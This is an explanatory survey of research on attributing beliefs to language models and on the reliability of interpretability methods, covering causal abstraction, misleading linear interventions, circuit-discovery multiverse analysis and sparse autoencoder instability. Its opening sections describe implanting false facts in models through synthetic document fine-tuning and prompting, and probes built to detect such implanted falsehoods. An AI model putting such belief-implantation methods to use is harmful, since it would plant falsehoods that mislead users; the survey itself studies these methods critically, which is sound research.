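In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 invented facts, from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive system prompt, a technique that edits individual associations in the weights, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other documents that take the claim for granted. They define *belief depth* by three properties: the model applies the claim in related tasks, keeps it under pressure, and represents it internally in a way that resembles how it represents genuine knowledge.

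For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the experimenters asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, having it criticise a text containing the claim, or letting another model argue against it for four turns. Of the three methods, weight editing did poorly on all the tests.

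| Test | Persuasive prompt | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the claim in related tasks | Mostly | Mostly |
| Keeps the claim under pressure | Often not | Mostly, except for some blatant falsehoods |
| Ordinary truth probe marks it as true | Mostly, except for the most blatant falsehoods | Mostly, except for the most blatant falsehoods |
| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods fails to find it | Rarely | Only for the most plausible claims |

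The first three rows all use Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompted model, results on the related tasks and the ordinary truth probe mostly support attributing the belief, while results on the pressure test often count against it. Slocum and colleagues rely on the pressure test to conclude that the prompted model doesn't genuinely believe the claim. This is plausible, but the test is harder for a prompted model to pass than for a trained one. The prompted model is told to accept the claim and then told to doubt it, so it may give up the claim just by following the later instruction.

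The result for ordinary truth probes also seems to contradict the role-play study, in which prompting barely affected truth scores on the same model. Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in Slocum and colleagues' format, and their results didn't change significantly, so the format probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The prompts had different purposes. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts written to convince the model that a claim was true, while a prompt to play Darwin gives no reason to think that Darwin was right about the aether. The studies also summarise the probe's results differently, one by the share of claims whose classification changes and the other by the average change in the probe's output.

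For the last row, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these to separate false from true and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every fact. With synthetic documents, the probe missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. It detected most of the others. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probe detected. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this.

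Success on the recent events also owes less to training than it appears to, because the untrained model already favoured many of the false versions. It had no data about the real events, and the researchers had picked surprising ones, so the invented alternatives often seemed more likely. The reported rates also exclude refusals, which made up about half of the model's responses to these questions before training and about a fifth after. A high rate of implanted belief is therefore weak evidence of training's effect until one subtracts the rate at which the untrained model gave the same answers.

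Training can also leave a model with no single belief to attribute. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Reactions to a late bus, and the choice of reference model

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) left the intended belief unstated in most of their training data. They trained ten models on a few hundred immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. A language model had written the reactions from the standpoint of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The researchers then used a questionnaire in which each item offers six replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply that a model gave the highest average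 log-probability per token. They left out the kinds of question covered in training and asked, for example, how the model would cope with an event or explain it.

Before training, models chose the reply for each of the six beliefs a sixth of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply for their trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often, averaged over the six beliefs.

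This change is measured against the untrained model, so training on anything could have caused part of it. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained three of the models on neutral replies to the same events. Neutral training alone made the models choose "worthy" more often, by 24.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 13.9 in Qwen3-8B and 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B. Training on "worthy" reactions added only 5.0 to 16.7 points to that. Much or most of the apparent effect of instilling this belief therefore disappears when the comparison is with the neutrally trained model.

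The average over all six beliefs hides this. Let $t_b$ be the share of items on which the model trained on belief $b$ chooses the reply for $b$, and let $u_b$ and $n_b$ be the corresponding shares for the untrained and the neutrally trained model. Every model picks one reply per item, so $\sum_b u_b = \sum_b n_b = 1$, and

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_b (t_b - u_b) = \frac{1}{6}\Big(\sum_b t_b - 1\Big) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_b (t_b - n_b).$$

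The average is the same for both references, and would be the same for a model that picked replies at random, so it can't show whether neutral training had an effect. The comparisons for individual beliefs can show this, and they support Wu and colleagues' main claim. Training on a belief led to more choices of that belief than neutral training did, for every belief and random seed in all three models.

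The result also depends on the scoring rule. Training may have made certain kinds of sentence more probable whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening to correct for this, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The questionnaire still can't show whether the model learned a belief or only a way of talking, because people who think they are incapable might also say so in any situation, and the subtraction would remove that too.

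It is also unclear whether the belief is about the model itself. Wu and colleagues asked the same questions about Sam, whose thoughts appeared in some versions of the training data, and about Jordan, who appeared in none. Within each version, the shifts in judgements about the model, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 points. "The model expects people in general to be incapable" fits these answers about as well as "the model believes that it is incapable".

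The best evidence that the training changed more than the models' choice of words comes from factual questions. When they had to answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions got about as many right as models trained on "capable" ones. When they could also say "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models on questions that both had answered correctly. Wu and colleagues had predicted this difference, and it appeared in all five sets of trained models. But the ratio compares models trained toward opposite beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the "incapable" training made models more hesitant, the "capable" training made them less hesitant, or both.

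## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

Steele and colleagues moved part of a network's activations from one text to another to learn how the network chooses between two colours. A similar swap can test a hypothesis about a whole computation. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the activations, and replaces that part with its value from a run on a different input. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

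A variable in such an algorithm often stands for a claim, such as "these two faces have the same expression". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest that activations have this content if they play the variable's causal role. The activations must carry the information and be capable of being wrong, and the network must use the information. A successful match therefore comes close to a belief attribution and, unlike a probe, seems to provide evidence that the network uses the information.

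### One swap on the hierarchical equality task

The *hierarchical equality task* presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches in a variable $B_1$ and whether the second pair matches in a variable $B_2$, then answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, with weights set by hand, that follows this algorithm. Its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four neurons:

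$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

The first two are both zero only if the first pair matches, so the researcher assigns them to $B_1$ and the other two to $B_2$. With $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, the rest of the network computes

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big),$$

and $y = 0$ means "yes". (The example works only if the two weights of 0.99 are negative, as here.) To test $B_1$, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source.

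| Run | Inputs | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base after the swap | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the base run, only the first pair matches. The swap replaces that value with "the first pair doesn't match", so neither pair now matches and the algorithm answers "yes". The network also answers "yes", although it answered "no" in both ordinary runs. Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention*, and the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

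Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen coordinates taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The analyst decides what kind of function $\phi$ may be. It can leave the neurons as they are, rotate the activation space, or transform it nonlinearly with a separate neural network.

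### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
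- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

These conditions are fairly weak. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, if one ignores numerical rounding.

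The proof works because the activations identify the input. The map can therefore calculate any variable of the algorithm from them and write its value into one coordinate, while other coordinates keep the remaining information. A swap can create combinations of coordinate values that no input produces, and the map can convert each of these into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

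An example from Geiger and colleagues shows this on a small scale. Suppose a system computes whether the first pair matches, $d_1$, but never checks the second pair separately. It calculates the final answer, $d_2$, directly from all four inputs and outputs it. Writing "yes" as $+1$ and "no" as $-1$, an analyst can define

$$b_1 = d_1, \qquad b_2 = d_1 \cdot d_2.$$

This map is invertible, and on ordinary runs $b_2$ correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. Swaps also work. But changing $b_1$ while holding $b_2$ fixed forces $d_2$, which is the answer, to change sign. The edit therefore directly sets the answer to the one the algorithm predicts, even though $d_1$ has no effect on the output.

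### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the variables for matching pairs were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. So the claim that the third layer represents whether the first pair matches depends on the class of map.

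The second task was *indirect object identification*. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The table compares the maps on networks with random weights.

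| Class of map | Hierarchical equality, random weights | Indirect objects, random weights (410M) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Lower, and rises during training | Far from perfect until the model learns the task |
| Small non-linear | Lower, and rises during training | Perfect only later in training |
| Large non-linear | Over 80% | Nearly perfect |

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The 410M model began to solve it only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm still aligned with them. Judged against the random-weights baseline, near-perfect IIA with such a map is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

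Linear maps do better on this baseline, because their IIA roughly follows the network's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps for this reason but can't justify the preference formally. But the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so these maps too may have learned part of the task.

Testing on unseen examples doesn't remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues calculated IIA on examples they had not used to train the maps, so the large maps can't have relied on memorising swaps. The likely explanation is that a random network preserves enough information about a sentence for the map, which is itself a neural network, to learn the rule. The map and network together then generalise like any other trained network, and we can't tell from the test score which of them contains the rule.

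A harder test, in which the training and test sentences shared no names, did produce a low IIA. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to make generalisation central to such analyses. But the low IIA is hard to interpret by itself, because the network may follow the algorithm for all the names even if the map learned only how the network encodes the old ones.

### Misleading directions

Allowing only linear maps would exclude the constructions in the theorem. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already described a problem with linear swaps in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the problem involves two perpendicular directions. Along $u$, the activations differ between inputs, but the difference doesn't affect later layers. Along $v$, the activations don't distinguish the inputs, but changing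 them would change the output.

Let $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and suppose the source and base differ by $h_s - h_b = 2u$. An analyst who swaps the coordinate along $w = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ gets

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot w\big)\,w = h_b + u + v.$$

The added $v$ changes the output, so the feature recorded along $u$ appears to control the output, even though it doesn't in an ordinary run.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation in an earlier layer may also point partly along directions that later layers ignore. The use of such a direction is therefore not enough to make an intervention misleading. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, report another of their arguments, that explanations found this way still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the output. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose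 of an explanation resolves the dispute. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the later published version of the original paper.)

It is fairly clear that a belief should help explain what a network does when nobody edits it, so controlling the network through edits isn't enough to attribute one. But Wu, Geiger and colleagues' first argument still means that an analyst can't dismiss a representation just because it lies partly along $u$.

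*Parasite Features* shows that the problem is more general. Suppose one direction separates inputs by some feature and another steers the output. If the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group, some invertible linear map makes the feature appear to control the output, even if the network never connects them. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

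Sutter, Yao and colleagues first tested this with a rule that English doesn't have, under which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. For Pythia-1B, they trained a map consisting of a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. Swapping the subject's gender through this map strongly changed whether the model preferred "is" or "are". A rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

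Their second example is more worrying because the attribution is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 to the tens column, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Swapping in "no carry" from the second sum should turn the answer to the first from 91 into 81. Earlier researchers had failed to get this result in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, but the slightly larger class of maps succeeded. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

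Deleting both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is larger than the typical variation among the random deletions, so the two directions may contribute slightly to addition. But 45% of all pairs of final digits require a carry, so a model that depended on these directions for carrying should have lost far more accuracy, unless other parts compensated. The model may still represent the carry in a non-linear way that this map did not capture.

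They compared these cases with ordinary subject-verb agreement. There, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. In the misleading cases, the inputs differed along one direction and the outputs along another. An analyst can check for this mismatch before treating a high IIA as evidence of use.

### Many explanations of one XOR network

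The theorem relies on very flexible maps, but Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations without them. They trained networks small enough that they could enumerate possible explanations instead of searching for one good one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. One is "$a$ or $b$, but not both", and another is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". On the first account, the network represents at an intermediate step that at least one input is 1, and on the second, that only $a$ is 1.

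Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. First, they listed the network's parts, or *circuits*, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. For each one, they looked for every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that gave a perfect IIA.

| What passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
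| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Minimal mappings with perfect IIA, for two algorithms | 159 |

Both tested algorithms had perfect mappings. In further experiments on logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

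These numbers partly exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm, so the 159 mappings contain just two accounts of what the network computes. XOR also has only four input combinations, so an interpretation has few chances to be wrong. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. But the counts may also be too low, because the searches left out circuit interpretations in which one gate is spread over several neurons, and the larger experiments considered only sparse circuits.

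A network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones also contained multiple valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention in *Evaluating Explanations* that Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. analysed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

### Ways to choose between explanations

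Restricting maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model, although researchers had found some in small recurrent networks. The restriction prevents large maps from solving the task themselves, but the carry example shows that a false explanation can still pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This might exclude some misleading matches, because the proof in *Parasite Features* amplifies small differences. It can't exclude all of them, because rotations don't lengthen vectors.

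Penalising complexity assumes that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and that researchers agree on what is simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and note that these measures may rank explanations differently. They also favour explanations that are *hard to vary*, meaning that no small edit to the explanation $E$ would increase

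$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. For an alignment, $k$ has to include the map. Otherwise the ABAB/ABBA algorithm looks like a simple explanation of a random network, when an eight-layer map is doing the work. Researchers faced the same trade-off with powerful probes and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

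Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if any map aligns the two, but they deny that such an implementation always explains the network's behaviour. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who solves the equality task by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. This reply assumes that the system has a general method and that researchers can say which new cases it should cover.

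Comparing the algorithm's output with the unedited network's easily rules out the random Pythia models, since the algorithm predicts "Juana" and the network hasn't learned to produce it. Choosing among algorithms for a trained network is harder. All the algorithms for hierarchical equality give the same answers, so new examples of the task can't distinguish them. A researcher would have to test something else, such as how quickly the network learns to report whether the first pair matches.

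Geiger and colleagues also emphasise that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. But these networks failed only on an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, and further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map was too small. Maps of this kind succeeded for the algorithms that compare pairs and for indirect objects.

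Finally, researchers can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison assumes that the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control behaviour. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a network's output. Accepting every explanation is a bigger problem for belief attribution, because the explanations conflict about what the network represents. An analyst who accepts every explanation of the XOR network can say that it represents the final answer, but not whether it first represents that at least one input is 1.

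## One circuit analysis run under 15,840 settings

The XOR network was small enough for researchers to list its explanations one by one. With a language model, a researcher can instead run one analysis under every combination of reasonable settings and count the different conclusions. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The conclusions are about which layers produce a behaviour, not what the model believes. The preprint is still relevant to belief attributions because it varies seven analyst choices in combination, while most studies of probes vary one or two.

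### Multiverses and specification curves

This method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* because researchers usually have several reasonable ways to exclude, transform and code their data.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method and a way to plot the results. They include only settings that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate each other. One example is a study reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind this result, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name. Together these allowed 1,728 reasonable analyses.

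The upper panel of a *specification curve* shows the estimated effects in order of size, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each estimate. For the hurricanes, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 additional deaths. Most were positive, but only 37 analyses (2.1%) supported the original finding. If names had no effect, a valid two-sided test at the usual 5% level would support that finding about 2.5% of the time by chance.

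The 1,728 results all come from the same storms, so they aren't independent evidence. To test them jointly, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun every analysis, and repeat this many times. This shows what the curve looks like when the names have no effect.

The analyst still has to choose what goes into the multiverse. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend registering this choice in advance. They also recommend reporting the settings that fail to run, which published papers usually leave out.

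### From a circuit to a claim

Mahale studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". To find a circuit, the researcher treats GPT-2 small as a graph of 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 small networks) joined by 32,491 edges. The method scores each edge by estimating how much the output would change if another signal replaced the one on that edge. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

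| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | Which measure of the output the edge scores refer to | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces the signal on an edge, such as zero or an average | 7 |
| Corruption | How to alter the prompt that supplies a replacement signal | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | How to judge a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must do on that metric | 3 |
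| Prompt | Which version of the sentences to use | 2 |
| Seed | Which sentences to sample | 5 |

All the options come from published implementations. Two of the ablation methods don't use an altered prompt, so there are $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of ablation and corruption, and

$$7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$$

settings in total. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

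Mahale was responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst with the same system and software would file a conflicting one. So Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a statement, and registered it with the rest of the plan before the main run. The program's main version reports which third of the layers dominates the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it has. The table gives the share of each of the nine possible claims.

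| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Let $n_c$ be the number of settings that lead to claim $c$, and $N$ the number of settings that lead to any claim. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different settings, picked at random, lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

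The *modal share* is the share of the most common claim, $\pi^* = \max_c n_c / N$.

Suppose ten analyses lead to the claim "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. Of the $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of analyses, $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 36$ agree. The flip rate is therefore $1 - 36/90$, or 60%, and the modal share is also 60%. If all four minority analyses had led to "late", the modal share would still be 60%, but the flip rate would fall to 53%.

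Unlike the rate of change $r$, the flip rate needs no reference analysis. In the first example, $r$ is 40% if the reference is one of the "early" analyses and 90% if it is the "middle" one. The average of $r$ over all ten possible references is 54%, but this includes comparing each analysis with itself. Multiplying by $N/(N-1)$ removes those comparisons and gives the flip rate of 60%.

For the 7,561 settings, the flip rate $F$ was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for nine possible claims, and the modal share was 41.1%. The two most common claims refer to opposite ends of the model. Mahale had proposed three standards for filing a claim, and even the most lenient requires a modal share of at least 80%, so this claim falls far short. The simplest statement in the study has only two possible versions, but it still flipped in 39.5% of pairs, against a maximum of about 50%.

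### How much of this is circuit size?

The circuits themselves also differed. In the median pair, 4% of the edges that were in at least one circuit were in both.

This sounds worse than it is, because the low median is mostly a result of differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and over a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the edges in the whole graph. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The sizes in the preprint imply that 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges the methods had chosen.

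Circuit size also affects the claims. Circuits of 10,000 edges all led to the same claim, almost certainly "early, distributed" given the counts in the table. These circuits account for about two thirds of the most common claim's share. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more also lead to only one claim, because they touch all 156 components. So the rule may return "early layers" partly because a circuit includes nearly every component.

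In the first of several controls, Mahale standardised one choice at a time by comparing only pairs of settings that shared it. Standardising the evaluation metric left a flip rate of 59.4%, and standardising any of the other six choices left at least 70%, so agreeing on any one choice would not solve the problem. The seed made almost no difference.

The second control compares only circuits with the same number of edges and drops the size class from the claim, leaving only the dominant layers. The flip rate was then 27.1%. With the size class kept in, the rate at fixed size averaged 27.5%, but it was 0% for circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges and between 34% and 58% at every smaller size. The average therefore understates the flip rate for circuits small enough to work as an explanation.

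The third control draws random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. At fixed size, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for the random ones. When all sizes are pooled, the order reverses, and the discovered circuits flipped more often than the random ones, whose rate was 67.7%. The discovered circuits' advantage at fixed size comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges the random circuits flipped less, but only because nearly all of them touch so many components that they lead to the same claim. The discovery methods evidently find something about GPT-2 small, though different settings often lead to different conclusions about where it is.

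### What limits the result

This preprint has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, with criteria for what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the preprint appeared.

The claim rule is open to dispute. It names a single dominant group of layers, so two circuits with nearly the same balance of early and late components can lead to opposite claims. A rule that reported the proportions would show less disagreement. Halving or doubling the boundaries between the size classes had little effect on the flip rate, which stayed between 72% and 75%.

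The discarded settings are a more serious problem, because they were 52.3% of the total and unevenly distributed. Mahale discarded 78% of the settings that used sufficiency, which measures whether the circuit can do the task by itself, and 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures what the model loses without the circuit. More than half of the surviving claims therefore rely on comprehensiveness.

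Many of the surviving circuits don't do the task. The smallest ones were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names. Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria exclude invalid analyses, and many researchers would reject a circuit like this before drawing any conclusions about layers. The 73.2% figure reflects what the software permits, which is relevant to an auditor, but careful analysts would probably disagree less often.

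The measured flip rate would fall if the software added methods that agree with each other. So the rate isn't necessarily a lower bound, though Mahale calls it one because the software leaves out some defensible methods.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation, perhaps because a network contains redundant routes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models on a copying task, where the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They kept the task and the discovery method the same and only chose tokens that were more or less common in the training data. They used four frequency bands and one mixed condition, with three samples of each, and obtained 75 circuits across the five models.

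Circuits for different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model, slightly less than circuits for the same band. Despite this difference, further tests suggest that the models process rare and common words similarly. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found only in one band's circuits to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on other bands rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on that band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between bands also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable.

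To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

If Mahale's circuits are also alternative routes for one mechanism, the flip rate only measures which route each analysis happened to select. In reply, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples, using Cohen's kappa,

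$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each circuit is right. The observed agreement was 60.3%, against about 59.7% by chance, so $\kappa$ was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

The kappa values support this reply less than they appear to. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, so the result for the smallest circuits shows only that they fail at the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time. If two such circuits make unrelated errors, they agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of examples and have a kappa of zero, even if they share a mechanism and each lacks a few different minor edges. Testing the objection would require finding circuits that do the task well and swapping edges or activations between them, as in the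 copying study.

The copying study doesn't refute Mahale either, because it varied the words in the prompts, not the method. But it gives reason to doubt some of Mahale's circuits. In the larger Pythia models, a method from the same family as most of Mahale's recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while the method Bayat Makou and colleagues preferred recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same sizes.

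Even if one mechanism has many adequate circuits, "early layers produce this behaviour" and "late layers produce this behaviour" can't both be right. The mistake would be inferring the location from a single circuit. The edges in an early-layer circuit and those in a late-layer circuit could each be enough to produce the behaviour.

### New samples and new seeds

Circuits can also change when the researcher keeps the method but draws new data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. Across inputs, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With the fast approximation that researchers normally use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

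Méloux and colleagues then found circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. They drew 100 new samples from the same examples, with replacement, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The average overlap was 79% with newly generated examples and 80% with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 80% under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

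Changing the method had larger effects. In one Llama model, two of the seven configurations had overlaps of 7% and 9% with the median circuit for their task. The 7% overlap was on indirect object identification, where every configuration's circuit gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of examples. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, disagreement between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about the behaviour's mechanism. The circuits also had at most 33 edges, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap a lot.

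Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several explanations meet the same standards, as in the XOR network. Better estimates or more data might reduce instability, but more data won't help analysts choose between explanations that meet the same standards. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses instability by seeking guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the dataset changes.

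In Mahale's analysis, the random seed only selected the prompts, and changing it made little difference to the claims. The seed matters much more for *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a *feature*, is a direction in activation space that researchers often describe in words, such as "adverbs that express frequency". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights.

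They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the vectors that detect a feature and once using those that write it back. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where they had four times as many features. Across nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

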